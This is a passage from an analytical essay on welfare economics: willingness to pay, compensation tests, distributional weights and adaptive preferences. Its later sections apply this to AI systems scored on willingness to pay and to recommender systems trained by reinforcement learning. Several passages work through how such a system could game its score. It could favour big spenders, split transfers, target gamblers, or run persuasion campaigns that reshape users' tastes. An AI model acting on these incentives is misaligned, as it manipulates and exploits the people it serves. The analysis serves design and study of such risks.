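Posner (2003) doesn't think this settles what society should do. In *The Economic Approach to Law*, a chapter of the same textbook, he writes that "there is more to justice than economics". His defence of efficiency requires only that it be one part of our ethical system, perhaps not the most important one.

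The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin rejected even this. *Is Wealth a Value?* (Dworkin, 1980) imagines that Derek, who is poor and ill, owns a book that is one of his few comforts. He would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya, who is rich, would pay $3 for it in case he wants to read it someday. If a tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, society becomes a dollar wealthier in Posner's sense. Dworkin thinks society is no better in any respect, so there is no gain to weigh against Derek's loss.

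This is a convincing argument against treating the total as good in itself. The total could still be a useful guide to something that is good, such as how well people's lives go.

Willingness to pay is no guide to what people with no money want. In a 2009 post on Econlib, Caplan imagined a world containing only a slave trader, 10,000 penniless orphans whom the trader owns, and a millionaire cannibal. The orphans can offer nothing for their own lives, so total willingness to pay is highest if the cannibal gets them all. Some readers objected that if the orphans owned themselves, no payment would persuade them to give up their lives. Caplan answered that efficiency analysis can start from any status quo, including one in which the trader owns them.

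### How good a guide is willingness to pay?

In *Willingness to Pay*, Bar-Gill estimates how badly wealth can distort a choice between helping a richer person and helping a poorer one. The main calculation uses American data from 2016 and assumes that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the wealth.

An American at the 60th percentile of wealth had about $170,000, and one at the 40th had about $50,000. For a small benefit, a policymaker who went by willingness to pay could favour the richer person even if the poorer one would gain more than three times as much. Between the 70th percentile ($280,000) and the 30th ($19,000), the policymaker could favour the richer person even if the poorer one would gain 14 times as much. For very large benefits, the ratio rises to about 17 for the first pair and 200 for the second, because the poorer person soon runs out of money to offer.

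These numbers depend heavily on how fast the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Bar-Gill also considers the case where welfare rises with the square root of wealth. For small benefits, the distortion then falls to a factor of about 1.8 in the first comparison and 3.8 in the second.

Who pays also matters. The figures above apply when somebody else pays, as when taxes fund schools. When people pay for their own benefits, willingness to pay is a much better guide. A poor family that won't spend £300 on a safer car seat may need the money for rent, and making them buy the seat could leave them worse off.

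This defence works for an ordinary shop because its customers give up their own money for what they get. It often doesn't work for a willingness-to-pay maximiser, which is scored on what people *would* pay. The maximiser may give the rich family the growth hormone for free and still count the full amount they would have paid.

American regulators avoid part of the problem by using averages. When they assess rules that save lives, they usually value a rich person's life the same as a poor person's, so a rule that saves 2,000 poor people beats one that saves 1,000 rich people at the same cost. But the Department of Transportation values an hour saved by air passengers more highly than an hour saved by bus passengers, because air passengers are richer. Averages also only work for benefits that everyone wants about equally, such as a lower risk of death, so they wouldn't help much with bicycles.

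### Would the system gain by moving money?

Suppose Ann would spend 10% of her wealth on the system's goods and Ben would spend 40%. Each has £100, so the level score is £10 + £40 = £50. If the system moves £50 from Ann to Ben, she would pay £5 and he would pay £60, raising the score to £65. The score rises because Ben is keener on the things the system counts, though he doesn't need the money more than Ann does.

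Few systems could take Ann's money outright, but one that gives financial advice or matches people with jobs could save its best help for people like Ben, who would spend much of the extra money on its products.

A change score also includes the £50 that Ann loses, which cancels Ben's gain, so the transfer by itself scores zero. The transfer also makes no difference to the score if the system supplies the goods in the same step. With the goods, Ann would need £90 to be as well off as she was at the start, but she has £50, so she is £40 short. Ben would need £60 and has £150, so he is £90 ahead. The total is £50, the same as the goods would have scored without the transfer.

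The system can get around this if the developer lets it restart the calculation after every action. It first makes the transfer, which scores zero. It then supplies the goods to people who now have £50 and £150, which scores £65. Splitting one change into two raises its score by £15. To prevent this, the developer has to measure every change from the same starting point.

Ann and Ben have different tastes. If two people have the same tastes, the effect of moving money depends on how quickly payment rises with wealth. Suppose someone with £100 would pay £10, and someone with wealth $w$ would pay

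$$v(w) = 10\left(\frac{w}{100}\right)^k.$$

Two people with £100 each give a level score of £20. The table shows what happens after £50 moves from one to the other.

| How payment rises with wealth | Poorer person pays | Richer person pays | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
| More slowly ($k = 0.5$) | £7.07 | £12.25 | £19.32 |
| In proportion ($k = 1$) | £5.00 | £15.00 | £20.00 |
| Faster ($k = 2$) | £2.50 | £22.50 | £25.00 |

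Concentrating wealth therefore raises a level score only if the amount people would pay rises faster than their wealth. If it rises more slowly, the system gains by making wealth more equal, and if it rises in proportion, moving money makes no difference. Nadia would pay a fixed share of her money for the bicycle, so a system couldn't gain by moving money between two people like her.

Poorer households spend a larger share of their income on food, and richer ones spend a larger share on luxuries. A system that sold bread would probably gain from equality, and one that sold yachts would gain from inequality. A general-purpose system's behaviour is harder to predict, because it can also choose what to make. In a very unequal society it would have more reason to make yachts.

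### Why a transfer counts as zero

The change score ignores the transfer because it measures everything in money. Ellerman (2014), in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor-Hicks efficiency-equity analysis*, uses an example from David Friedman to show how much the result depends on measuring in money. Mary has an apple worth 50 cents to her and a dollar to John, and he buys it for 75 cents. Measured in dollars, moving the apple creates 50 cents of value and moving the money creates none, since a dollar is worth a dollar to anyone.

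Measured in apples, the result is reversed. An apple is worth one apple to anyone, so moving it creates no value. The 75 cents is worth one and a half apples to Mary but only three-quarters of an apple to John, so moving the money from John to Mary creates three-quarters of an apple of value. An economist who used this measure would recommend that John give Mary 75 cents, and would treat who gets the apple as only a question of distribution.

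Ellerman concludes that the division between efficiency and distribution rests on a fallacy. This criticism is fair against anyone who claims to have *discovered* that transfers create no value. A developer who knowingly chooses money as the unit commits no fallacy, but has decided that the score will not depend on who has the money.

Measuring value in a different unit would build in different decisions. Suppose the system used hours of a person's own working time. £50 would be worth half an hour to a lawyer who earns £100 an hour and five hours to a cleaner who earns £10 an hour. Moving £50 from the lawyer to the cleaner would count as a gain of four and a half hours.

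### How a small lead grows

Even if pure transfers score nothing, a system can make some people steadily richer as a side effect of what it does for them. Bar-Gill describes how this happens with government policy. The first policy favours whoever would pay most for it, which changes who has wealth. That changes what people would pay for the second policy, and so on.

Suppose a system can give one person a personal assistant each year. Whoever gets it earns an extra £10,000 and has a more pleasant year, and anyone would pay a tenth of their wealth for the pleasantness alone. Clara has £101,000 and Dev has £100,000. The assistant is worth £20,100 to Clara and £20,000 to Dev, so Clara gets it. The extra £10,000 widens her lead, so she gets it again the next year.

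After ten years Clara has £201,000 and Dev still has £100,000. Her pleasant year now counts for £20,100 and his for £10,000, although they enjoy the assistant equally. The system never took anything from Dev, and each decision was the best available by a change score. Sharing the assistant would have produced as much extra income.

Charging for the assistant would change the result. If Clara paid the full £20,100 in the first year, she would have less money than Dev by the second. Her payment would go to the system's owner, whose wants would then count for more.

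People who see this coming have a reason to bid more at the start, because the first decision affects all the later ones. Bar-Gill points out that a far-sighted person could outbid a short-sighted one who would benefit more. The process also makes willingness to pay a worse guide to welfare over time, because it is least reliable when wealth is most unequal.

This bears on Hanson's hope that losses and gains even out over many decisions. In a comment on Caplan's post at Econlib, Wei Dai asked for evidence that everyone would eventually gain, and quoted a summary of the economist Ian Little's 1950 argument that nothing guarantees it. Losses might even out if the decisions were independent, but each loss makes Dev more likely to lose again.

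### Changes that score well in both directions

As Scitovsky found, a change and its reversal can also both pass the tests. Suppose a farm can grow 20 kilos of coffee and 10 of tea, all owned by Sam, or 10 kilos of coffee and 20 of tea, all owned by Rosa. Sam likes a kilo of tea as much as three of coffee, while Rosa likes a kilo of coffee as much as three of tea.

1. Under the first plan, Sam's crop is worth 50 kilos of coffee to him.
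2. If the farm switches to the second plan, Rosa could give Sam all 20 kilos of tea. That is worth 60 kilos of coffee to him, so he would be better off than before, and she would still have 10 kilos of coffee. The switch passes the Kaldor–Hicks test.
3. Under the second plan, Rosa's crop is worth 50 kilos of tea to her.
4. If the farm switches back, Sam could give Rosa all 20 kilos of coffee, which is worth 60 kilos of tea to her, and keep 10 kilos of tea. The switch back passes too.

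Nobody has to pay the compensation, so the whole crop could go back and forth between them forever. Feldman describes Scitovsky's remedy of approving a change only if reversing it would fail the test, which would rule out both switches.

Just, Schmitz and Zerbe (2012) argue in *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* that reversals matter little in practice. If what the economy can produce stays the same, reversals happen only with inferior goods, which people buy less of as they get richer. Otherwise they require a change that lets the economy produce more of some things but less of others, which Just and colleagues consider a short-sighted way to describe what an economy can do. This is reassuring for an agency assessing one bridge, but less so for a system that searches millions of options for a high score, because it might find the rare cases.

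Adding up gains and losses in money is even less consistent than the Kaldor–Hicks test. According to Feldman, the economist Robin Boadway showed in 1974 that merely redistributing a fixed stock of goods can produce a positive total, and that reversing the redistribution can also produce one.

Suppose there are 100 kilos each of coffee and tea, and tea always costs £1 a kilo. This time Rosa always spends 80% of her money on coffee, and Sam spends 20% of his on it. When they have £100 each, coffee also costs £1 a kilo. The system then shifts spending power to Sam. Because Rosa was the main buyer of coffee, its price falls to 50p. The coffee and tea together are now worth £150, of which Rosa has £33 and Sam has £117.

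At the new prices, Rosa would need £57 to be as well off as before, so she is £24 short. Sam would need only £87, so he is £30 ahead. The change scores about £5.50. If the system then reverses it, Rosa gains £42 and Sam loses £34, which scores another £8. The two changes together score about £13.50, although Rosa and Sam are back where they started.

The first gain appears because cheaper coffee would let each of them get back to their old level of satisfaction for less money, by drinking more coffee and less tea. They can't both do this, since there are still only 100 kilos of coffee. So a transfer scores zero only if it doesn't change prices, which a large system couldn't count on. Measuring from a fixed starting point would again remove the gain from repeated cycles, but the one-way transfer would still score £5.50.

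### How much sellers depend on a few customers

Some businesses already rely on people like Ben. Swrve, a marketing company, reported in 2014 that 0.15% of players provided half the revenue from purchases inside the mobile games it tracked. A House of Lords committee reported in 2020 that the British gambling industry made 60% of its profits from the 5% of gamblers who had a gambling problem or were at risk of one. The same year, the Guardian reported Gambling Commission findings that one betting company took 83% of its deposits from the 2% of customers in its VIP scheme.

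These heavy spenders aren't necessarily rich. In 2021 James Close and colleagues combined survey data on *loot boxes*, which are random prizes that players buy inside video games. The top 5% of spenders accounted for about half of the spending. People who spent more tended to have more symptoms of problem gambling, but not higher incomes. The data were self-reported, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, like Ben, these customers seem to stand out more for the share of their money they spend than for how much they have.

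A willingness-to-pay maximiser would depend on such customers less than a games company does. A million players who would each pay £1 for a free game add £1 million to the maximiser's score but nothing to the company's revenue. The maximiser would still gain a lot by finding more people like Ben, or by helping those it had found get more money.

### Giving poorer people's money more weight

Economists have a standard remedy for the effect of wealth, which is to multiply each person's gains and losses by a *distributional weight* that is larger for poorer people. A common formula is

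$$\text{weight} = \left(\frac{\text{median income}}{\text{person's income}}\right)^{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ represents how fast money loses its value as people get richer. Bar-Gill derives similar multipliers by asking what someone of middling wealth would pay for the same benefit. In the comparison between the 60th and 40th percentiles, the poorer person's payment needs multiplying by 2.2 to 2.6. Between the 70th and the 30th, the multiplier ranges from about 8 to 25, depending on the size of the benefit.

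The American government briefly encouraged weights of this kind. Circular A-4 is the Office of Management and Budget's guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. A revision in November 2023 allowed agencies to use weights and suggested an $\varepsilon$ of 1.4. A dollar would then count as $2.64 for someone on half the median income and as 38 cents for someone on twice the median. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the office to revoke the revision and reinstate the 2003 version, which has no such weights and calls for a separate description of who gains and who loses.

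Ng (2016) argues in *Posner's Wealth Maximization for Welfare Maximization* for keeping efficiency and equality separate. The usual reasoning is that taxes and benefits can help poor people more cheaply than distorting the choice of projects can, so every pound should count equally when choosing projects. This makes sense if a government does redistribute, but a developer can't assume that one will, especially if the system itself is making wealth more unequal.

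Weights can give the wrong answer if the developer applies them only to benefits. Suppose someone on half the median income would pay £10 for a gadget that costs £15. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1.4, the benefit counts as £26, so supplying the gadget looks worthwhile. But if that person has to pay for it, the cost should count as £40.

The weights can also go wrong in a level score. If Ann and Ben's weights are based on wealth instead of income, with £100 as the median and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, moving £50 between them in either direction leaves the score at £50, because the weights cancel the effect of wealth on what they would pay. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1.4, the system gains by making Ben poorer. When he has £100, what he would pay counts as £40. When he has only £50, he would pay £20, but that counts as £53. The system's score would rise even if it destroyed his money. A change score would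 avoid this, because it would also count the £50 he lost, at a higher weight.

Income weights would not protect the gamblers either. A system that raises what someone would pay for a bet by £10 scores £10 if that person has the median income and £26 if they have half that. Without some other change to the objective, weighting would make poorer people with a weakness for betting more attractive targets.

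## Judging outcomes when preferences change along the way

Giving poorer people's money more weight corrects for differences in wealth, but it doesn't help when people's tastes change. Economists judge an economy by how well it gives people what they want, and this standard shifts if the economy also affects what they want. In *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker compares this problem to measuring a table with a rod whose length depends on the table.

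Von Weizsäcker suspects that economists kept assuming fixed tastes for so long because they saw no other way to judge an economy by people's own wants. Dixit and Norman valued the situations before and after tastes changed by one set of tastes, old or new, but this gives two answers when the old and new tastes disagree. Von Weizsäcker wanted a single answer, and he thought economists could find one if they knew how tastes change, much as an engineer can measure with a metal rod that expands in the heat if they know how much it expands.

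### What if tastes never change?

*De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) denied that there was a problem. It proposed that economists treat tastes like the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On their account, people use goods, time and skill to produce what they really want, such as the enjoyment of music. People's tastes stay the same, but the amount of goods, time and skill they need to satisfy them changes.

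Suppose an hour of Bach gives a beginner one unit of enjoyment and a practised listener two. If an hour of free time is worth £10 to both, a unit of enjoyment costs the beginner £10 and the practised listener £5. People may therefore listen to more Bach as they gain experience, even if their tastes don't change.

Heroin works the other way. If a dose gives a new user ten units of euphoria and a long-term user only five, each unit costs the long-term user twice as much. A long-term user who cuts back from ten units of euphoria to eight needs 1.6 doses instead of one, so they take more heroin but get less euphoria.

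This approach would give economists a rod of fixed length, but it has a serious cost, which shows up in Stigler and Becker's treatment of advertising. They calculate the price of what the buyer really wants as

$$\pi = \frac{p}{g},$$

where $p$ is the price of the product and $g$ is how much of the wanted thing the buyer believes each unit provides. Suppose a face cream costs £20 a jar, and an advert convinces people that it works twice as well as they had thought. Then $g$ doubles, and the price of smoother skin halves.

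Stigler and Becker apply this formula whether the belief is correct or not. They also calculate a household's real income by dividing its full income, which includes the value of its time, by an index of prices like $\pi$. A false advert therefore raises the buyer's real income by their measure.

They were trying to explain behaviour, not judge welfare, and they admitted that nobody could prove their hypothesis directly. Their hypothesis might predict sales of face cream very well, but it can't show whether the buyers benefited, because improving the cream and lying about it can have the same effect on $g$.

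### Tastes that follow what people have

Von Weizsäcker accepts that tastes change and looks for a pattern. He calls preferences *adaptive* if people value what they have more highly, compared with the alternatives, than they would if they had something else. Write $y \succ_x x$ when someone used to $x$ prefers $y$ to $x$. Preferences are adaptive if, for every $x$ and $y$,

$$y \succ_x x \quad \Rightarrow \quad y \succ_y x.$$

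For example, someone in Berlin who would rather live in Paris will still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed tastes also satisfy this condition, so the theory includes them as a special case.

The condition still allows people to prefer $x$ when they are used to $x$ and $y$ when they are used to $y$. Von Weizsäcker proposes choosing between them by asking whether a series of smaller changes, each of which the person would welcome at the time, leads from one to the other.

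Suppose an arts club gives Leila 2 concerts and 12 films a year. In one version of von Weizsäcker's two-good example, someone used to $x_1$ concerts and $x_2$ films accepts $y_1$ concerts and $y_2$ films if

$$\frac{x_1}{y_1} + \frac{x_2}{y_2} < 2.$$

| Leila is used to | The club offers | Left-hand side | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 concerts, 12 films | 8 concerts, 6 films | 2.25 | No |
| 2 concerts, 12 films | 5 concerts, 8 films | 1.90 | Yes |
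| 5 concerts, 8 films | 8 concerts, 6 films | 1.96 | Yes |
| 8 concerts, 6 films | 2 concerts, 12 films | 4.50 | No |

Leila refuses to go straight to 8 concerts and 6 films, but she would get there in two steps and then refuse to go back.

No series of welcome changes can bring her back to where she started, either. Two positive numbers that add up to less than 2 always multiply to less than 1, so the number of concerts times the number of films rises whenever she accepts a new package. Here this product rises from 24 to 40 to 48, and it would have to fall for her to return to the start.

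Von Weizsäcker's Theorem 1 extends this result to adaptive preferences in general, under some further assumptions. Theorem 2 shows that if there are no circles, there is a single stable ranking, which he writes as $V$. One basket of goods ranks above another exactly when a series of welcome changes leads from the second to the first. For Leila, $V$ is concerts times films. It doesn't depend on what she is used to, so it could serve as a fixed measure.

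Economists could in principle work out $V$ from how people respond to prices once their tastes have had time to adjust. In this example, a lasting 1% change in the relative price of concerts would change Leila's mix of concerts and films by about 0.5% at first and 1% once her tastes had adjusted.

Von Weizsäcker needs one more assumption to treat a higher $V$ as an improvement in the person's life. This assumption, the *Improvement Axiom*, is that people prefer a series of welcome changes to staying where they are, even though they know their tastes will change along the way.

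### When welcome changes go in a circle

Without adaptive tastes, a person can lose money through trades they welcome. Von Weizsäcker imagines owning a piano and selling it for €500. If his tastes are anti-adaptive, he wants a piano more once he doesn't have one, so he buys a similar one for €700. Somebody then gives him €200, which puts him back where he began even though he welcomed all three changes.

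He argues that such people would lose money to clever traders until they learned better, and that evolution would have selected against them. He also cites experiments in which people value a coffee mug more once they own it. More ambitiously, he treats the success of Western societies as a kind of proof that preferences are adaptive, because anti-adaptive preferences would make behaviour too unpredictable for laws and markets to work.

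In a 2014 comment, *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty*, the economist Christoph Vanberg finds adaptive preferences plausible but rejects this proof because it assumes that preferences must be either adaptive or anti-adaptive. Other patterns could also make behaviour fairly predictable. For instance, people might get attached to their homes but bored with their clothes.

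Adaptive preferences alone don't prevent circles, as von Weizsäcker shows with three options. Suppose they are phones:

- People used to phone A like B best and C least.
- People used to phone B like C best and A least.
- People used to phone C like A best and B least.

Everyone who switches to their favourite is glad afterwards that they did, so these preferences are adaptive. But people will go from A to B to C and back to A.

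Theorem 1 rules this out by assuming that people can have goods in any proportion, that more of everything is better, and that tastes vary in a regular way. With more than two goods, it also assumes that if someone can get from one basket to another by a detour, they could get there through a mixture of the two instead. These assumptions are reasonable for concerts and films, but less so for phones, jobs or friendships, which people can't mix so smoothly. A system that searched for profitable circles might find some there.

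Theorem 2 also assumes that what people end up buying on a given budget doesn't depend on the tastes they started with. Addictions with tipping points break this assumption. Von Weizsäcker accepts that people can then get stuck with something that ranks low on $V$, because every small change looks worse. He suspects this happens to whole countries. The British, Germans and Swiss each strongly prefer their own way of paying for health care, and he thinks two of the three could probably do better.

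### Is the end of the path really better?

Vanberg doubts that the Improvement Axiom holds for drinking or smoking habits. The example of the office worker who took up free coffee shows why. The worker preferred coffee to no coffee both before and after forming the habit, so these preferences are adaptive and $V$ must rank coffee above no coffee, even though the habit left the worker £1 a day worse off.

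$V$ leaves out this loss because it uses only comparisons that a person makes at one time, with one set of tastes. Von Weizsäcker designed it this way because he didn't want to assume that anyone could compare satisfaction before and after a change in taste. But that comparison is what matters for the coffee drinker.

Vanberg also points out that the Improvement Axiom concerns preferences between whole sequences of events, but von Weizsäcker uses it to rank the end of a sequence above its beginning. Leila might like moving gradually from films to concerts because she enjoys variety, without thinking that the last year was better than the first.

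Ranking the end points could also justify coercion. If 8 concerts and 6 films are better for Leila, the club could impose them at once, as a parent might force a child to learn the piano. Vanberg thinks this conflicts with von Weizsäcker's commitment to free choice. If the aim is for Leila to choose for herself, nobody needs a single correct ranking of what she might choose, and it doesn't matter whether her preferences are adaptive.

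### Does cost–benefit analysis survive?

Suppose a bridge costs £10 million, and people would pay £12 million for it before it exists. Once it opens, they arrange their lives around it and would pay £15 million. The bridge is worth building by both their old tastes and their new ones. If people got tired of it, they might later value it at only £9 million and regret building it.

Von Weizsäcker's Theorem 3 gives conditions under which this regret doesn't happen, apart from ordinary mistakes. If preferences across society are adaptive, a project that passes when judged by people's earlier tastes also passes when judged by their later ones. Economists can then keep judging projects separately, provided each one has little effect on other prices. In *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences* (2005), he had been more cautious, writing only that Kaldor–Hicks analysis was "likely to remain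 valid".

The proof takes only a few lines because the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. Von Weizsäcker argues, but doesn't prove, that preferences across society are probably adaptive if individual preferences are. He also assumes that society approves of whatever people freely do within their legal rights, and that these rights are well designed, meaning that when someone changes their behaviour, they gain at least as much as everyone else loses.

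He thinks an unregulated monopoly fails this condition and doubts that social networks meet it. A single AI system that supplied much of what people buy would probably fail it too.

Theorem 3 also works in only one direction. If people would pay £8 million for the bridge beforehand and £12 million afterwards, the bridge fails when scored by their initial tastes but passes when scored by their final tastes. The theorem doesn't settle which score is right.

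### Persuasion without consumption

In the model behind these theorems, only a person's own past consumption changes their tastes, so Leila comes to like concerts by going to them. The theorems do not cover a system that could change her tastes before she had been to a concert, by talking to her, choosing what she reads and showing her what her friends are doing.

With such a system, even someone with adaptive tastes can pay to end up back where they started. Suppose Nadia has a red bicycle, and a campaign makes her willing to pay £20 to swap it for a blue one. The swap costs £5 to arrange, and she pays £10. She gets used to blue, until a second campaign makes red look better and she swaps back on the same terms. She welcomed both swaps, but she has a red bicycle again and £20 less. A system that valued each swap by her tastes at the time would count a gain of £30, before subtracting the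 cost of the campaigns.

*Freedom and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker, 2024) treats imitation as another case of adaptive preferences, since people come to like what their neighbours buy. But imitation depends on what somebody actually consumes, whereas a persuader can push tastes towards something nobody has tried.

In the 2013 paper he also asks why a change in taste should be legitimate when a new product causes it but not when an advert does. He suggests objecting only to adverts that keep people in a worse position than the one they would otherwise have settled in, as cigarette adverts may do. He thinks adverts for harmless products would probably pass this test.

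The test makes sense if an advert shifts people's preferences once and their own habits determine how those preferences change afterwards, because $V$ then stays the same and can show which position is better. It gives much less guidance about a system that never stops persuading. Nadia's taste for blue might last only as long as the campaign, but $V$ describes what she would settle on if nobody were influencing her.

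Von Weizsäcker (2017), in *The Normative Co-evolution of the Market Economy and Democracy*, adds that people's influence on one another's preferences is legitimate only if those influences compete. Like Hayek's defence of advertising, this offers little reassurance if most people rely on one system for advice. Competition may not be enough, since rival apps could compete to be the most habit-forming.

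### Products that people approve of afterwards

Von Weizsäcker worries that a society of people with adaptive preferences would rarely try anything new. Most people favour what they are used to, so a majority would vote against many projects they would have come to like. He thinks markets solve this problem through *preference entrepreneurs*, who launch products that most people would have rejected and rely on tastes adapting. His main example is Steve Jobs at Apple.

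It is a good defence of innovation, and voters would probably have rejected some products they now value. But manipulation can follow the same pattern. In the example from Carroll and colleagues, Bob objects to becoming a conspiracy theorist but approves once he is one.

Adaptive preferences make later approval weaker evidence that a choice was better for people. Suppose the residents of a town would reject buses if they were used to trams, and trams if they were used to buses. Whichever company started service first could point to public approval. That approval would show that people had adapted, but not that the company had made the better choice for them.

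A stricter test, from von Weizsäcker's theory, is whether people could have reached the new situation through steps they would have welcomed at the time. Bob's case fails if he would have objected to the first step. But the test would not stop a system from gradually leading Nadia from a cheap first bicycle to a club and then to a year of habit. As long as her tastes change only because of her own cycling, the result counts as an improvement. That may be right for cycling, but by the same reasoning the coffee would count as an improvement too.

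### Asking what people want to want

Other approaches use a judgement less closely tied to the want itself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines offering someone an addictive drug. They would wake every morning with a strong desire for another injection, and the desire would become very painful if they didn't get one within an hour. Parfit would give them all the drug they need. The injections would be neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and the person's life would otherwise be unchanged.

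A theory that adds up satisfied desires implies that the drug makes this person's life better, because it gives them a strong desire every day and satisfies it. Parfit thinks hardly anyone would agree. A level score has the same flaw. If the person would pay £30 each morning to avoid the pain, the score rises by £10,950 a year. A change score measured from before the first injection includes the cost of the drug but no benefit.

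Parfit's remedy is to count *global* preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of it. Most people would rather live without the addiction than be addicted and always get the drug. This works well in his example, but a system might change global preferences too. If the drug also made people glad to be addicts, someone would have to decide whether to count their preferences from before or after the first injection.

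Some economists use a similar idea, that people have preferences about which preferences to have. Von Weizsäcker objects that this only moves the assumption of fixed tastes up a level, since it treats the higher preferences as given. His criticism is fair if the higher preferences are as easy to influence as the lower ones, but they may be harder to influence. For example, a smoker can crave cigarettes for decades and never stop wanting to quit.

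In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (2021), Douglas Bernheim, Luca Braghieri, Alejandro Martínez-Marquina and David Zuckerman model people who can partly choose their own outlook. These people judge the future by a mixture of their current outlook and the one they expect to have. The weight on the expected outlook depends on a trait called mindset flexibility.

Suppose Omar values his life in the city at 5. He currently values a life on a farm at 2, but he expects to become someone who would value it at 10. If he gives a quarter of the weight to his future outlook, the farm is worth $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 10 = 4$, so he stays in the city. If he gives it half the weight, the farm is worth 6, so he moves.

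This describes real decisions about careers and children better than a model in which people consider only their present tastes. As a standard for judging outcomes, however, it doesn't explain how much weight people should give their future outlook. Someone who gave it all the weight would accept nearly any change that came with a promise of contentment, and a system could gain by encouraging people to think that way.

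### Where a want came from

The philosopher Jon Elster asked instead how people come by their wants. His book *Sour Grapes* (1983) is named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster thought people adjust their wants in this way without noticing, and he distinguished this from deliberately training oneself to want less. He saw no reason for society to give much weight to a preference that people have only because they couldn't get anything else.

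Von Weizsäcker sees Elster's idea as closely related to his own, but the two men draw nearly opposite conclusions. Von Weizsäcker treats the tendency to discount what one can't have as part of the regular pattern that makes welfare economics possible, while Elster takes it as a reason to distrust the preferences it shapes.

Elster's concern is also a reason not to always judge outcomes by initial tastes. Suppose Vera stopped wanting a bicycle years ago because she couldn't afford one. If a system revives her interest and offers her one cheaply, this counts as demand creation when judged by her initial tastes, although the system may have restored a want that poverty suppressed.

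Elster suggested checking whether the person is free to do otherwise. If the fox could easily reach the grapes and still left them alone, he probably doesn't like grapes. This check is useful for resignation but not for advertising, because someone who wants trainers because of an advert is still free not to buy them. To judge that want, a designer would need a fuller account of which influences are acceptable. Elster didn't claim to have one, and treated autonomous wants as roughly those left after ruling out the known distortions.

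### Judging options instead of wants

The economist Robert Sugden would stop using preferences to judge outcomes. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma 2020) discusses his criticism of economists who assume that each person has consistent preferences hidden beneath their mistakes. Sugden sees no good reason to believe in this rational inner self.

In a 2013 experiment, Scott Halpern and colleagues asked seriously ill patients to choose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. 77% chose comfort when the form had that option already ticked, compared with 43% when it had longer life ticked. The researchers then explained what they had done and let the patients change their answers, but only two out of 132 did. Many of these patients may have had no settled preference to discover.

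Under Sugden's *opportunity criterion*, it is better for people to have more opportunities to get whatever they might turn out to want, at a price that others would accept, even if their wants are inconsistent or unstable. By this standard, cutting the bus service harms Nadia even if she cycles everywhere, because she might want the bus next year, while a new product that leaves everything else available doesn't harm her, however it changes her tastes.

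The criterion would therefore identify a system that raises willingness to pay by removing alternatives, without requiring anyone to choose between old and new tastes. But it would miss most persuasion, which, like the demons in Galbraith's example, changes what people want without reducing what they can buy.

It is also hard to apply to people who want fewer options, such as the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment who limited their own phone use. Being able to set a limit on Monday is an opportunity, but setting it removes an opportunity to use the phone on Tuesday.

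## When a learning system comes to shape the people it serves

A score that rises when people's tastes change will produce a system that changes them only if the system has some means of influence and its training leads it to use them. A vending machine scored on willingness to pay would do better if its customers craved crisps, but it can't create the craving. By contrast, a chatbot that tells good stories may change what its users enjoy even though nothing in its score rewards the change.

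Researchers have mostly studied this with recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos or products that people see. These systems usually maximise clicks or time spent instead of money, but the problem has the same structure because what they show people affects what those people later want.

### A reward that changes with the person

Carroll and colleagues, who gave the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, use a model in which the reward function itself can change. Let $\theta_t$ be a person's state of mind at step $t$, including their tastes, beliefs and mood. Each action $a_t$ can change both the state of the world, $s_t$, and the person. Write $r(a_t, s_t; \theta_t)$ for the rating that a person in that state of mind gives the action. If the person rates each step as they are at that moment, the total over $H$ steps is

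$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(a_t, s_t; \theta_t).$$

This is a current-taste score applied over time. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a system by trial and error to increase its total reward. Recommender systems trained this way come close to using such a score, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

Carroll and colleagues define influence as any departure from how a person's tastes would have developed if the system had done nothing. The system has an incentive to influence the person if every policy that achieves the best score involves such a departure.

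Bob's ratings are −100 at first and +100 once he is converted, so influencing him scores $-100 + 100(H-1)$ over $H$ steps, while leaving him alone scores zero. The two options tie at two steps, and at ten steps influencing him scores 800 more.

The same arithmetic works in money. Suppose a campaign costs $K$ in the first month and raises what someone would pay by $g$ in every later month. It raises the total score if

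$$H > 1 + \frac{K}{g}.$$

If a system runs a monthly bicycle repair service, and a £12 campaign would make Nadia willing to pay £2 a month more for it, the campaign breaks even after six months. A system that plans eight months ahead would run the campaign, while one that plans six months ahead would gain nothing from it.

This assumes that her new enthusiasm lasts. If it fades, the campaign takes longer to pay for itself and may never do so.

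| Share of the effect left after each month | Most the campaign can ever bring in | Shortest horizon at which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No limit | 8 months |
| 90% | £20 | 10 months |
| 80% | £10 | None |

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a person who has one of two sets of tastes and can't go back after switching. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the switch than it ever could without it, influencing the person becomes the best policy once the horizon is long enough. Any reward lost at first only affects how long the horizon has to be. The result doesn't apply if the new tastes fade, because the switch is then reversible, which is why the last campaign in the table is never worth running.

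### Why a short horizon isn't a complete answer

The obvious precaution is to make the system plan less far ahead. This rules out some kinds of influence, because a system trained on interactions that last a day can't practise a method that takes six weeks. It makes other kinds unprofitable, as with Nadia's campaign.

But a short horizon can encourage influence that does damage later. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less afterwards. A system that optimises only for the next click will always choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes after its horizon ends. YouTube explored longer horizons, which can include that loss, partly for this reason.

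Suppose a pushy sales message would get an extra £3 from Nadia this month but make her willing to pay £1 less in each later month. The message would raise the score over any horizon shorter than four months. If its effect lasts, the £12 campaign raises the score over any horizon longer than seven months. A horizon of five or six months would rule out both, but the designer would have to know these figures in advance, and they would differ for another campaign.

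### Do tastes lie on the path to the score?

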